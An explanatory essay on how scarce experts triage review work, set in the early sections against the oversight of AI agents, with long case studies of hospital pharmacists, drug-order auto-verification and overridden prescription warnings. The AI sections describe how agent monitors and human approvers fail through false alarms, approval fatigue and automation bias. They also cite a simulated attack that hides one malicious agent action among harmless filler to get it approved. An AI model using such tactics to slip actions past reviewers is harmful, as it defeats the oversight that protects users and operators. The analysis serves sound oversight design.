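# How Scarce Experts Triage Review Work, and What Carries Over to Overseeing AI Agents

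## What a scarcity ratio measures and how triage works

Many organizations let a piece of work take effect only after a qualified person has checked it. A pharmacist reads a doctor's drug order before a nurse gives the drug. A security engineer reads a change to a program before the company releases it, and a privacy specialist reads the plan for a feature that will collect personal data. These experts take years to train, and there are usually far too few of them for the work. A software company may have one security engineer for about a hundred developers, and a hospital pharmacist may face hundreds of orders in a shift. Organizations therefore use triage, a term from emergency medicine that here means any rule for deciding which items an expert sees, in what order, and what happens to the rest.

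Experts are now also asked to review the actions of AI agents. Hospitals and software companies developed their triage rules for work that people produce at a human pace. Whether those rules still hold for work that agents produce depends on a few quantities that are easy to define but often hard to measure.

### People per reviewer and items per reviewer

The scarcity ratio is the number of items, or of people producing them, per qualified reviewer. The term is descriptive, since no field has a settled name for this ratio. Counting items can suggest a quite different level of scarcity than counting people.

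Counting people is easy, and it is a fair guide to a reviewer's workload as long as each person produces about the same amount from year to year. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the lines of code that each engineer merged (added to the company's shared codebase) per day stayed level from 2021 through 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Engineers then began to have Claude write the code, and by the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If a firm with one security engineer for 100 developers went through the same change, its ratio in people would still be 100 to 1, but the reviewer would have eight times as much code to review. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. This caveat matters less for review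 workload, because a reviewer has to read the lines whether or not they were productive.

Counting items is closer to the real burden, but someone has to decide what an item is. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug may get back one finished change, which a colleague reviews once. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that the session that produced the change may have run to hundreds of steps. Each step could also count as an item. Items also differ in size, so three hundred drug orders and three hundred design reviews give the same ratio but involve very different amounts of work. Calculating the workload requires multiplying the ratio by the minutes each item takes. Comparing a ratio with its own past values is safer than comparing it with the ratio in another profession.

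### What an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, to complete a task. It acts through tools, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) bases its definition of an agent on them. A person gives the agent a goal, such as finding out why a test is failing. The model picks an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to pick the next action. This loop continues until the agent finishes or stops to ask a question. The person doesn't write out the steps, so nobody has reviewed them in advance. One short instruction can lead to hundreds of steps, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) observes that they arrive faster than a user can meaningfully review them. One person can also run several agents at once. *Risks and Controls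 for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when activity compounds with the number of agents while the number of overseers stays the same.

Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026 fit this account. On its developer interface, 87% of agent actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give the agent more freedom. The data do not separate these explanations.

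### The arithmetic of triage

Coverage is the share of all items that an expert examines. Prevalence is the share of items that are harmful or wrong. A triage filter may be a written rule, a questionnaire or a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories). Its sensitivity is the share of harmful items that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless items that it lets through. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are harmful. It is easy to confuse with sensitivity, but a filter can flag nearly all the harmful items even when nearly all the items it flags are harmless.

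Let N be the number of items, p the prevalence, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. There are Np harmful items, and the filter flags Nps of them. There are N(1 − p) harmless items, and the filter wrongly flags a fraction 1 − c of those. The number of flags is therefore

N[ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

and the positive predictive value is ps divided by the expression in square brackets. A reviewer then reads the flags and recognizes some fraction d of the harmful items among them, so the harm caught is

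N × p × s × d.

Suppose an organization's agents carry out 100,000 actions a day, of which 100 (0.1%) are harmful. Its filter has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, so it flags 90 of the harmful actions and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 4.3% of the 2,088 flagged actions are harmful. At two minutes each, reading them takes about 70 hours, or a seven-hour day for ten reviewers. If the reviewers recognize 80% of the flagged harmful actions, they catch 72 of the original 100. The filter missed ten of the remaining 28, and the reviewers read and passed the other 18.

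Reading everything would take about 476 reviewers. At the same 80% detection rate, they would catch 80 harmful actions, eight more than the ten reviewers caught. This probably overstates the benefit of reading everything, because a reviewer who sees one harmful action in a thousand may well detect a smaller share of them than one who sees one in twenty-three. If detection fell below 72%, the 476 reviewers would catch fewer than the ten. Duke Clinical Research Institute's *AI in Clinical Development* reports that participants in a January 2026 think tank on AI in late-stage clinical trials reached a similar view, though without a calculation, that human oversight remains necessary but reviewing every AI output is not feasible at scale.

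It helps to change one input at a time and see what moves. The reviewers' detection rate stays at 80% throughout.

| Change to the example | Flags per day | Share of flags that are real | Hours of reading | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,088 | 4.3% | 70 | 72 of 100 |
| Specificity 99% | 1,089 | 8.3% | 36 | 72 of 100 |
| Specificity 95% | 5,085 | 1.8% | 170 | 72 of 100 |
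| Sensitivity 99% | 2,097 | 4.7% | 70 | 79 of 100 |
| Prevalence 0.01% | 2,009 | 0.4% | 67 | 7 of 10 |
| Prevalence 1% | 2,880 | 31% | 96 | 720 of 1,000 |

When harm is rare, almost all the flags that reviewers check are false alarms. A tenfold fall in prevalence saves them three hours and makes each flag a tenth as likely to be real, but raising specificity by one percentage point halves their workload. Raising sensitivity usually adds more work than the table shows, because most filters have a single threshold, and lowering it to catch more harm also lets in more false alarms.

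Some organizations set the threshold very high. OpenAI ran a monitor over its own coding agents for five months, and IT Brief UK reports that it covered tens of millions of trajectories (records of an agent's work on a task). About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human staff, and many of these came from deliberate tests. That is fewer than one escalation per ten thousand trajectories, compared with roughly one flag per fifty actions in the example. The human workload is tiny, but the escalation rate doesn't measure how much the monitor missed. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every interaction employees reported separately, which is reassuring about the kinds of problem employees notice.

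This difficulty is general. An organization can count its flags and work out how many were real, but prevalence and sensitivity both depend on how much harm is in the items that nobody read. The direct way to estimate that is to read a random sample of them, which takes a lot of time when prevalence is low. In the example, 97,912 actions go unflagged each day and ten of them are harmful. A reviewer would have to read about 9,800, on average, to find one. That would take about 326 hours, more than four times as long as the organization spends reviewing all of its flags.

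### When detection falls with load

The calculation so far treats d as a constant, but in a study of 36 people overseeing agents, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that the rate at which participants detected defects varied substantially from task to task, while their confidence stayed flat. Many of them ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. A detection rate of 80% may also be too high. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants approved or refused an agent's actions one at a time. They approved 40% of the actions that overreached, so their detection rate was about 60%. At that rate, review would catch 54 harmful actions in the example.

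Detection also tends to fall as a person answers more requests. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many warnings or requests, most of them harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as the point at which people no longer attend closely to what they approve. In the clearest measurement, an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers were answering prompts in the middle of a coding task, so the decline is more useful than the rates themselves, which are a poor guide to what a dedicated expert would detect. Fatigue also makes a long run of approvals hard to interpret. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and other evidence from software practitioners, suggests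 that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving, and need not mean that trust has grown.

If detection falls with load, then d depends on the number of flags, and the filter's false alarms take up reviewers' time and also cause harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to some capacity, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions, chosen to be hard and mostly dangerous. With a capacity of 50 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through, whereas sending 72% of the actions let 22% through.

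We can apply the same curve to the 100,000 actions, assuming a capacity of 50 and reviewers who start fresh each morning. Each of the ten reviewers gets about 209 flags, average detection is 47%, and the team catches 42 harmful actions instead of 72. Raising the filter's specificity to 99% reduces each reviewer's load to 109 flags and raises average detection to 71%. The team then catches 64 harmful actions, although the filter flags no more of them than before. Even a filter with 99% specificity and only 80% sensitivity does better than the original, with 57 caught. It misses twice as many harmful actions, but reviewers have fewer flags to check and so catch a larger share of the harmful actions it does flag.

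Turan says plainly that the shape of the curve is an assumption, and the finding that more review can mean less safety follows directly from it. The turning point would come later if reviewers tired more slowly, took breaks or shared the queue with more colleagues. The model is also optimistic in assuming that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. It seems reasonable to conclude that false alarms cause reviewers to miss some harm, but to leave open how much until someone fits the curve to real reviewers.

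An attacker can also add to the reviewer's load. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker hides one malicious action among harmless filler. When the filter sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, fifty filler actions got the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When it sent 26%, the attack began to succeed only at about a hundred filler actions. Sending fewer routine actions to the reviewer therefore raises the amount of filler an attacker needs, but doesn't prevent the attack.

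### When the reviewer follows the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Unlike fatigue, it can affect the first item of the day. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* singles out a study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of the effect. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and twelve of the remaining forty were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. The researchers made up the suggestions and chose their error rate, so the percentages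 do not carry over to a clinic with a real tool.

People do not always favor AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the US Military Academy and members of the general public both rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The experiment tested only one form of bias toward AI, acting on a bad suggestion. It did not test the form that a triage filter encourages, which is missing a problem because the AI did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is.

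Multiplying s by d treats the reviewer's detection rate as independent of what the machine concluded. But a reviewer who sees the machine's verdict first may have a high d on the cases the machine got right and a low d on the cases it got wrong. The two checks would then fail on the same items more often than chance would produce, and measuring d on all cases together would hide these correlated misses.

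### The designs in use

Organizations have tried many ways of changing these quantities. Nine designs recur, often in combination.

- Universal review sends every item to an expert, so that everything depends on the expert's own detection rate.
- Exemption by category lets whole classes of item through unread because harm in them is rare or minor, as when a hospital's system releases certain medication orders without a pharmacist's review (auto-verification).
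- Tiered warnings sort alerts by severity and make the most severe ones hardest to dismiss, up to a hard stop, which the person or agent making the request cannot dismiss at all.
- Ranking puts items in order of estimated risk, and the experts work down from the top until their time runs out.
- Self-declaration with escalation relies on whoever produced the work to answer questions about it, and an expert sees only the items whose answers point to a risk.
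- Safe defaults are tools or environments built so that a class of harmful outcome cannot easily occur, which lowers the prevalence and removes the need to review for it.
- Dropping the tail means that the experts openly stop examining items below some level of priority.
- Random audit has experts read a sample of the items that would otherwise go unread, which gives an estimate of what the filter misses.
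- Default-allow lets an item proceed when no reviewer responds in time, so that coverage falls on the busiest days.

The choice among them can change the workload far more than any adjustment to a filter. Only 0.8% of the nearly one million agent actions that Anthropic sampled appeared irreversible. If the organization in the example exempted all other actions, its experts would have 800 to read each day, about 27 hours of work for four people. Whether the exemption is worthwhile depends on how much of the harm comes from those 800 actions. Claude classified each action in isolation, but a series of individually reversible actions can still have an irreversible result.

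## Hospital pharmacists who check almost every drug order

Pharmacists in American hospitals review almost every drug order, from laxatives to chemotherapy. The practice is old enough that researchers have measured what pharmacists catch and how they cope with busy shifts. A group at the Mayo Clinic has also tested how written rules would have handled the same orders.

Clinical pharmacology and clinical pharmacy are separate professions that both work on the safety of medicines. Clinical pharmacology is a small medical specialty, mostly of physicians who study how drugs act in people and advise on difficult cases. Clinical pharmacy is a branch of pharmacy and is far larger. Pharmacists do most of the checking of hospital orders, and most of the evidence on triage comes from pharmacy too. Pharmacists work through a queue, and the hospital's computers record when a pharmacist opened an order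 and what happened to it. Specialists who advise on a few hard cases produce much less data.

Staffing varies a good deal between hospitals. Cabri, Barsegyan and colleagues (2021) studied 11 US hospitals, eight of which reported having between 11 and 30 beds for each pharmacist who took part in checking orders. The hospital with the lowest ratio had 360 beds and about 33 such pharmacists, while the one with the highest had 886 beds and about 30. Beds are only a rough guide to workload, since a patient in intensive care may need many more drugs than one recovering from minor surgery.

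### From the doctor's signature to the bedside

The doctor fills in an electronic form with the drug, dose, route and frequency. Software compares the order with the patient's record and may warn about an allergy, an interaction or a duplicate. Once the doctor signs, the order joins a queue. A pharmacist opens it, looks at whatever seems relevant in the record, such as kidney function or the patient's other drugs, then approves, changes or rejects the order.

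Nurses cannot take a routine drug out of the ward's automated dispensing cabinet (a computer-controlled drug cupboard) until a pharmacist has approved the order (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023, *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*). At the bedside, the nurse scans barcodes to confirm that the patient, drug and dose match the order. If the order has the wrong dose, the scan will still show a match, so catching the error depends heavily on the pharmacist's check.

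Pharmacists in other countries check far fewer orders. In most of Finland, where clinical pharmacists are scarcer, they check only certain orders, such as those for high-alert drugs, and only on weekdays. Nurses can give the drug before the check. Helsinki University Hospital became the first in the country able to check orders before the drug is given, after it installed a new record system between 2018 and 2021.

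In the United States, accreditation rules keep the share of orders reviewed high. The Joint Commission's *Medication Dispensing* guidance, last updated in August 2023, requires a pharmacist to review all orders, with limited exceptions. A hospital may skip the review when waiting for it could harm the patient, but it should check those cases afterwards to make sure staff aren't using the exception for convenience. It may also skip the review when one practitioner controls the ordering, preparation and administration of a drug, as can happen in an emergency department. The guidance interprets the standards in force before January 2026, when an updated medication chapter took effect, according to the Joint Commission's *Accreditation 360* (2025) training material.

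When a hospital pharmacy closes at night, a Joint Commission performance goal requires another qualified health professional to review orders in the pharmacist's absence. A pharmacist still reviews every one of these orders when the pharmacy opens, but the patient may already have taken the drug.

Pharmacists do catch serious errors this way. In the study by Cabri and colleagues, pharmacists at 11 hospitals intercepted 7,187 prescribing errors in six weeks of early 2019. Local reviewers judged that almost half could have caused serious harm and that 175 (2.4%) could have been life-threatening. One doctor meant to order 16 units of insulin but ordered 16 units per kilogram of body weight, which came to 984 units. Another order was for heparin, which prevents clotting, for a 95-year-old woman who had come to the hospital with rectal bleeding and already took warfarin, which has a similar effect.

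These numbers are less useful for judging how many errors pharmacists missed. Documentation was voluntary, and hospitals recorded between 4 and 87 catches per 1,000 patient-days. The hospital with the most pharmacists per bed recorded 22, below the median of 39, so the range may reflect documentation habits as much as the quality of the checking. Cabri and colleagues counted the harm caught but could not estimate the pharmacists' detection rate, and they say the frequency of missed errors needs further study.

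### The cost of reading routine orders

In *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, Ojha, Anderson and colleagues trace the case against universal review to a 2009 paper by Flynn. Flynn did not dispute that pharmacists catch errors, but objected that they could do more valuable work with the time universal review takes. Many orders are low-risk and highly standardized, and acknowledging them takes little thought but a lot of clicking. Pharmacists could spend that time on patients whose treatment is complicated.

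The argument depends on whether a hospital can tell in advance which orders are safe to leave unchecked. A simple dose limit would have stopped the order above for 984 units of insulin without a pharmacist reading it. The heparin order could have had a normal dose and schedule, but it was dangerous because the patient was already bleeding. A rule would catch that only if somebody had thought to write it and the record held the bleeding in a form that software could read.

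The time saved by skipping checks also matters. Dakwa and colleagues, whose work Ojha and colleagues summarize, timed pharmacists on orders of low, medium and high complexity. Their data suggest that pharmacists would save 4.1 to 7.6 seconds per order if they stopped checking the simple ones, but they could not establish that checking takes longer as orders get more complex. A few seconds per order adds up in a large hospital, but because the time is scattered across many orders, a pharmacist can't necessarily use it to visit a patient.

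Flynn's case would be stronger if reviewing routine orders also made pharmacists worse at reviewing dangerous ones. Skipping the routine orders would then improve safety directly, however pharmacists used the time saved.

### Errors per shift and errors per order

The evidence that pharmacists make more errors on shifts with more orders often comes from a study at a large medical center in Houston. It recorded 92 errors in 1,887,751 orders verified by 50 pharmacists between July 2011 and June 2012, or 4.87 errors per 100,000 orders. According to Pharmacy Times' *What Makes Pharmacist Mistakes More Likely?* (2015), pharmacists made 2.58 errors per 100 shifts when they verified between 100 and 200 orders in a shift, 8.44 when they verified 201 to 400, and 11.11 when they verified more than 400.

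These figures look inconsistent. A pharmacist who checks 300 orders a shift needs about 333 shifts to check 100,000 orders. At 8.44 errors per 100 shifts, that would be about 28 errors per 100,000 orders, nearly six times the overall rate.

The likely explanation is that each "shift" here covers the whole pharmacy. The thesis behind the study, *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* (Gorbach, 2013), defines workload as the average number of orders verified per pharmacist per shift. The study year had 366 days, so at three shifts a day it had 1,098 shifts. Those shifts and the 92 errors can be divided among the three workload bands in a way that reproduces all three published rates to two decimal places. A standard chi-squared test on the resulting counts gives p = 0.007, the value Gorbach reports for workload. The shift and error counts below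 are therefore reconstructed, but they are very unlikely to fit this well by accident.

| Average orders per pharmacist | Pharmacy shifts | Recorded errors | Errors per 100 shifts | Errors per 100,000 orders, if staffing were constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 155 | 4 | 2.58 | about 3.2 |
| 201 to 400 | 628 | 53 | 8.44 | about 5.3 |
| Over 400 | 315 | 35 | 11.11 | about 4.6 |

The last column is a rough estimate that assumes the same number of pharmacists worked every shift and averaged 150, 300 and 450 orders each in the three bands. On those assumptions, errors per order rise from the quietest shifts to the middle ones, then dip slightly. But the quietest band contains only four errors, and two more reports would have raised its rate to the overall average. Staffing also varied. If the quiet shifts had fewer pharmacists, they handled fewer orders than assumed, and their true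 error rate per order was higher than the table shows.

The Houston data show more errors on busy shifts, but this would happen even at a constant error rate per order, because pharmacists handle more orders on those shifts. The data therefore don't show that each order gets a worse check. A manager can use the per-shift figures to estimate how many errors to expect on a given day, but not to determine whether pharmacists would check the remaining orders better if they were sent fewer routine ones.

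A bigger problem is that the count relies on voluntary reports, so it includes an error only if somebody noticed it and reported it. At two children's hospitals that Cabri and colleagues cite, pharmacists intercepted between 4.5 and 4.9 errors per 1,000 orders. If the Houston pharmacists caught errors at a similar rate and missed only the 4.87 per 100,000 orders that staff reported, they caught about 99% of all errors. Pharmacists may read hundreds of orders a shift, so it is much more likely that most missed errors went unreported. Staff may also be less likely to file reports when they are busy, in which case the count understates errors on the shifts where the question matters most.

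The published harm rates correspond to two errors that harmed a patient, 71 that reached a patient with less serious results, and 19 near misses. Kevin Garey, one of the researchers, told Pharmacy Times that his main impression was "how remarkably safe the order entry verification process was overall". Given how the errors were collected, it is safer to conclude only that harm was rarely traced to a pharmacist's miss.

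Counting errors caught can be a better measure than counting reported misses. Pharmacists at an English teaching hospital identified fewer errors per order on their busiest days, but they were recording their own catches, so some of the drop may again be because they wrote down fewer of the errors they caught.

A hospital can find errors without relying on reports by checking orders again after the pharmacist has approved them. ECRI's *Pharmacotherapy Alerting System Reduces Order-Verification Errors* (2013) describes a 900-bed hospital that used software to check each approved order. Pharmacists got feedback soon after each alert, which made their checking more accurate. A program like this finds only the errors its rules describe, but its checks are equally thorough on quiet and busy days.

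### The Mayo Clinic's test of written rules

Ojha and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group with sites in several US states, used rules to screen drug orders before a pharmacist did, and asked which orders could skip human review. Six clinical pharmacists chose ten drugs from the twenty that their colleagues verified most often. Most were routine, such as acetaminophen, laxatives and drugs for nausea, but the team included some riskier ones, such as potassium chloride, to test the system's limits.

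For each drug, the experts wrote down when an order would need no further review. The rules covered the dose, route and frequency, allergies, laboratory results, duplicates and interactions, and excluded patients at high risk because of factors such as age or weight. An order had to meet every condition to pass. The team then built the rules into the record system as silent alerts. From April 5 to April 10, 2022, the system checked every eligible order against the rules while pharmacists reviewed the same orders as usual. The pharmacists couldn't see the results, so automation bias could not affect their decisions.

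The pharmacists approved 13,133 of 13,404 orders as written. The other 271 were changed or stopped before approval, and Ojha and colleagues counted these as failures.

| | Rules passed the order | Rules flagged the order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist approved as written | 7,388 | 5,745 | 13,133 |
| Order changed or stopped | 105 | 166 | 271 |
| Total | 7,493 | 5,911 | 13,404 |
| Share changed or stopped | 1.4% | 2.8% | 2.0% |

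The rules would have spared pharmacists from reviewing 56% of the orders. If a changed or stopped order counts as a problem, the rules flagged 61% of the problem orders (the sensitivity) and passed 56% of the others (the specificity). Ojha and colleagues treat a passed order as the positive result, so their paper reports 56% as the sensitivity and 61% as the specificity.

They were most interested in the finding that pharmacists had approved 98.6% of the orders that passed the rules. But pharmacists approved 98.0% of all orders, so passing the rules cut the share of problem orders only from 2.0% to 1.4%. The rules let through 105 of the 271 problem orders. If the hospital had instead picked 56% of its orders at random to skip review, about 151 would have gone through.

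The average also hides large differences between drugs. For potassium chloride, which can stop the heart in overdose, the rules flagged 30 of the 31 problem orders, but only by sending 71% of all potassium orders to a pharmacist. For acetaminophen, the rules barely separated problem orders from the rest, as 3.8% of flagged orders were problems, compared with 3.6% of those that passed.

Whether this filter is as poor as it looks depends on what counts as a problem. The researchers reviewed the patients' charts to find out why each of the 105 orders had been changed or stopped. Thirteen orders had two changes, so the reasons add up to 118.

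| What happened to the order | Number |
|---|---|
| Change of schedule | 51 |
| Duplicate of another order | 19 |
| Prescriber stopped it before the pharmacist approved it | 14 |
| Different dispensing location | 9 |
| Different form of the product, such as a tablet for a capsule | 7 |
| Lower dose that would also have passed | 6 |
| Laboratory or heart-test result | 5 |
| Pharmacist stopped it, with no documented reason | 5 |
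| Patient was not taking the drug | 1 |
| Higher dose | 1 |

Most of these were adjustments. Pharmacists moved doses of a stomach drug to before meals, or changed "every six hours" to "four times a day" so patients could take more of their doses in the daytime. The rules had detected all 19 duplicates, but they passed the copy the pharmacist rejected and flagged the copy the pharmacist kept. In the 14 cases where the prescriber stopped the order, the pharmacist may not have been involved. The researchers found no change that pointed to a significant safety concern.

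Some caution about the schedule changes is warranted because the reviewers in Cabri and colleagues' study rated 60% of timing errors as potentially serious. But that figure covers all kinds of drugs, and the changes at Mayo were mostly to drugs for which an hour either way makes little difference.

The 166 problem orders that the rules caught did not get the same chart review, and many of them may also have been adjustments. If so, the 61% sensitivity mostly measures whether the rules agree with pharmacists about scheduling, and the sensitivity for orders that would have harmed a patient could be very different. The simulation produced too few clearly dangerous orders to estimate the sensitivity for those.

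The pharmacist is also an imperfect standard because a harmful order that both the pharmacist and the rules approved would have counted as a success. Nobody reread the 7,388 orders that both had passed, or established how many of the 5,745 orders that only the rules flagged were false alarms and how many were problems the pharmacists had missed. Pharmacists also didn't all use the same methods. The rules for one nausea drug checked the previous seven days for a worrying heart tracing, while some pharmacists used tracings from months before.

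The checking times give some reason to doubt that every order gets the full review the rules call for. Half of the orders took 10 seconds or less, and pharmacists passed a quarter of all orders in 4 seconds or less. Ojha and colleagues had expected such a review to take much longer. By comparison, in *Pharmacist Remote Review of Medication Prescriptions for Appropriateness*, a pharmacist who reviewed the full records of children in intensive care needed 8.9 minutes for each record, plus 0.8 minutes for each additional drug.

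A four-second approval could reflect careful work as well as habit, because the Mayo clock restarted after each approval. A pharmacist who read a patient's record carefully and then approved five orders in a row would show one long time and four short ones.

The simulation also bears on Flynn's argument about time. Ojha and colleagues estimate that the rules would free 28.7 hours of pharmacist time a week across all the hospitals, less than one full-time job. They multiplied the number of passed orders by the median time per order and scaled the result up to a week. A quarter of orders took 34 seconds or more, so the average was above the median and the saving was probably larger. But the estimate leaves out the work of maintaining the rules. Each set took one to three hours to build, and the researchers say the biggest challenge is keeping the clinical guidance behind the rules up to date.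 The ten drugs are also a small part of what a hospital prescribes, so rules for more drugs could save more time, though those savings would be harder to get.

### Orders that skip the pharmacist

Many hospitals already let some orders skip pharmacist review, mostly under the exceptions for emergencies and for practitioners at the bedside. *A 'catch-22' in hospital drug autoverification*, in Becker's Hospital Review, cites figures from the American Society of Health-System Pharmacists (ASHP) showing that the share of hospitals that reported using auto-verification rose from 51.6% in 2016 to 73.4% in 2023. A hospital that auto-verifies a single drug counts the same in these figures as one that auto-verifies hundreds, so the growth is compatible with the Joint Commission's ban on "a blanket practice" of auto-verifying selected drugs.

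Emergency departments have the strongest case for skipping the pharmacist's check, because patients can't wait and the doctor who orders a drug is often in the room when the nurse gives it. But the doctor's presence guards against some errors better than others. A doctor at the bedside can see an allergic reaction start, but won't necessarily know that a colleague ordered the same antibiotic an hour ago.

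When Providence Portland Medical Center in Oregon first adopted electronic records, its emergency department let most orders bypass the pharmacist and required review only for a short list of high-risk drugs. In August 2024 it reversed this policy, and pharmacists now review nearly everything except a small group of low-risk drugs that patients need urgently. The change matters most for drugs that nobody thought to list, because they now get reviewed by default instead of bypassing the pharmacist.

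Ceftriaxone, a common antibiotic that the old policy had let through without review, appeared in the department's safety reports more often than any other drug. A list of high-risk drugs is based on how much harm one error can do, but a drug of moderate risk can cause more harm in total if doctors order it often enough. Ceftriaxone may also have appeared most often simply because it is so common.

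*Impact of restricting medication auto-verification on patient safety in the emergency department* (2026) describes a study that compares ceftriaxone orders from the year before auto-verification was restricted with those from the year after, counting safety events, including duplicate orders and wrong doses. The study was still under way in April 2026, so it is too early to say whether the restriction made patients safer.

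The study's design will make its results hard to interpret. The researchers chose ceftriaxone because it had the most reported events, and a drug with an unusually high count tends to have fewer events the next year even if the hospital changes nothing. Pharmacists who now read the orders may also report more events than before, which would raise the count. The study measures delay from the pharmacist's approval to the dose, so it leaves out the wait for approval, where a new review step would add delay.

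ASHP set up a working group on auto-verification because no industry-wide guideline existed. The group heard from regulators and accreditors and took case studies from the Mayo Clinic and Advocate Health, another hospital group. Its framework, published in July 2025, recommends that hospitals agree on safeguards with their state board of pharmacy, make sure the auto-verification system has reliable information about each patient, such as contraindications, and develop standards for high-risk drugs such as opioids.

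The group also described a "catch-22", which Becker's Hospital Review reports as a general problem. Regulators will not accept wider auto-verification without evidence that it is safe, and hospitals can't gather that evidence without using it. The Mayo simulation shows a partial way out, which is to run the rules silently while pharmacists still read every order. A hospital can do this for as long as it likes without adding any risk to patients.

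A silent run can't provide a better standard than the pharmacist's ordinary ten-second check. For that, a hospital would need a second pharmacist to read a random sample of the passed orders slowly. At 8.9 minutes each, the pace of the intensive care review, 500 orders would take about 74 hours. If none of the 500 were harmful, the hospital could be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful orders was below about 0.6%. At Mayo's volume, that rate would still mean 45 harmful orders among the 7,493 that passed. A sample of 500 would be enough to expose clearly unsafe rules, but showing that the rules were safe would require a much larger one.

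## Prescription warnings at three levels of severity

The software that checks a doctor's order before a pharmacist sees it usually issues so many warnings that doctors dismiss the great majority of them. Hospitals have tried to fix this by sorting the warnings into tiers, from notes that a doctor can ignore to hard stops that block the order. The middle tier is the hardest to design, because someone has to decide whether the doctor's reason for going ahead is good enough. Two Shanghai hospitals handle that decision in nearly opposite ways.

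### Why doctors override most warnings

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of drug interaction warnings and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of them. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The rate for allergy warnings can be even higher. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham Hospital overrode 98.9% of the 101,492 allergy warnings they received in 2023.

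Many warnings are irrelevant because the software uses little information about the patient. The Alabama system warns even about drugs related to one on the patient's allergy list, and only 9.7% of its warnings involved the listed drug itself. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the warning, usually after staff had recorded the allergy.

The drug interaction software at University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium searched for interacting drugs prescribed up to seven days apart, so it could warn about drugs the patient never took together (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022, *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*). Half of the hospital's "very severe" interaction warnings concerned two drugs that prevent clotting, and doctors mostly replied that they were switching the patient from one to the other. Another third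 concerned pairs of drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, but the software did not check the patient's electrocardiogram.

Severity labels don't help much if nearly everything gets the top label. For *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (2024), Biady, Lee and colleagues showed 20 Australian clinicians the 20 most frequent interaction warnings at one teaching hospital. The drug database classed all 20 as "major-contraindicated". Some concerned standard drugs for nausea after surgery, and one hospital doctor described clicking past those warnings almost daily. A pharmacist suggested that if every warning is labelled "Major", the word may start to seem less important.

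### Whether the overrides were wrong

Careful doctors can have a high override rate. If 95% of warnings are false alarms, a doctor who makes no mistakes will override 95% of them. At Leuven, where doctors overrode 88.2% of the very severe warnings, pharmacists read the reasons for 14,320 overrides and judged that 96.8% needed no action. In the other 453 cases, they sent the doctor a recommendation. In 88 of these, the patient was at serious risk because they had active prescriptions for two anti-clotting drugs at once, and the doctors accepted the pharmacist's advice every time.

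Overrides in other studies look much worse. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found that reviewers judged at least 63% of allergy overrides appropriate in every study that assessed them, but for overrides of interaction warnings the figure ranged from 0% to 95%.

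Some of this variation comes from how researchers choose their cases. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 68.2% of 496 overrides appropriate at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The sample came from the 62 providers with the highest override rates, so it may not represent their colleagues. Many of the inappropriate overrides raised the patient's risk of heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. In Sweden, *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit.

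Doctors in Alabama overrode 98.5% of warnings about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others, and this small difference may be a sign of habit. Physicians there told the researchers informally that they often anticipate the false alarms and pick a meaningless reason for the override, such as the one already selected. But many of their patients had taken the drug before, so the overrides could have been both habitual and correct.

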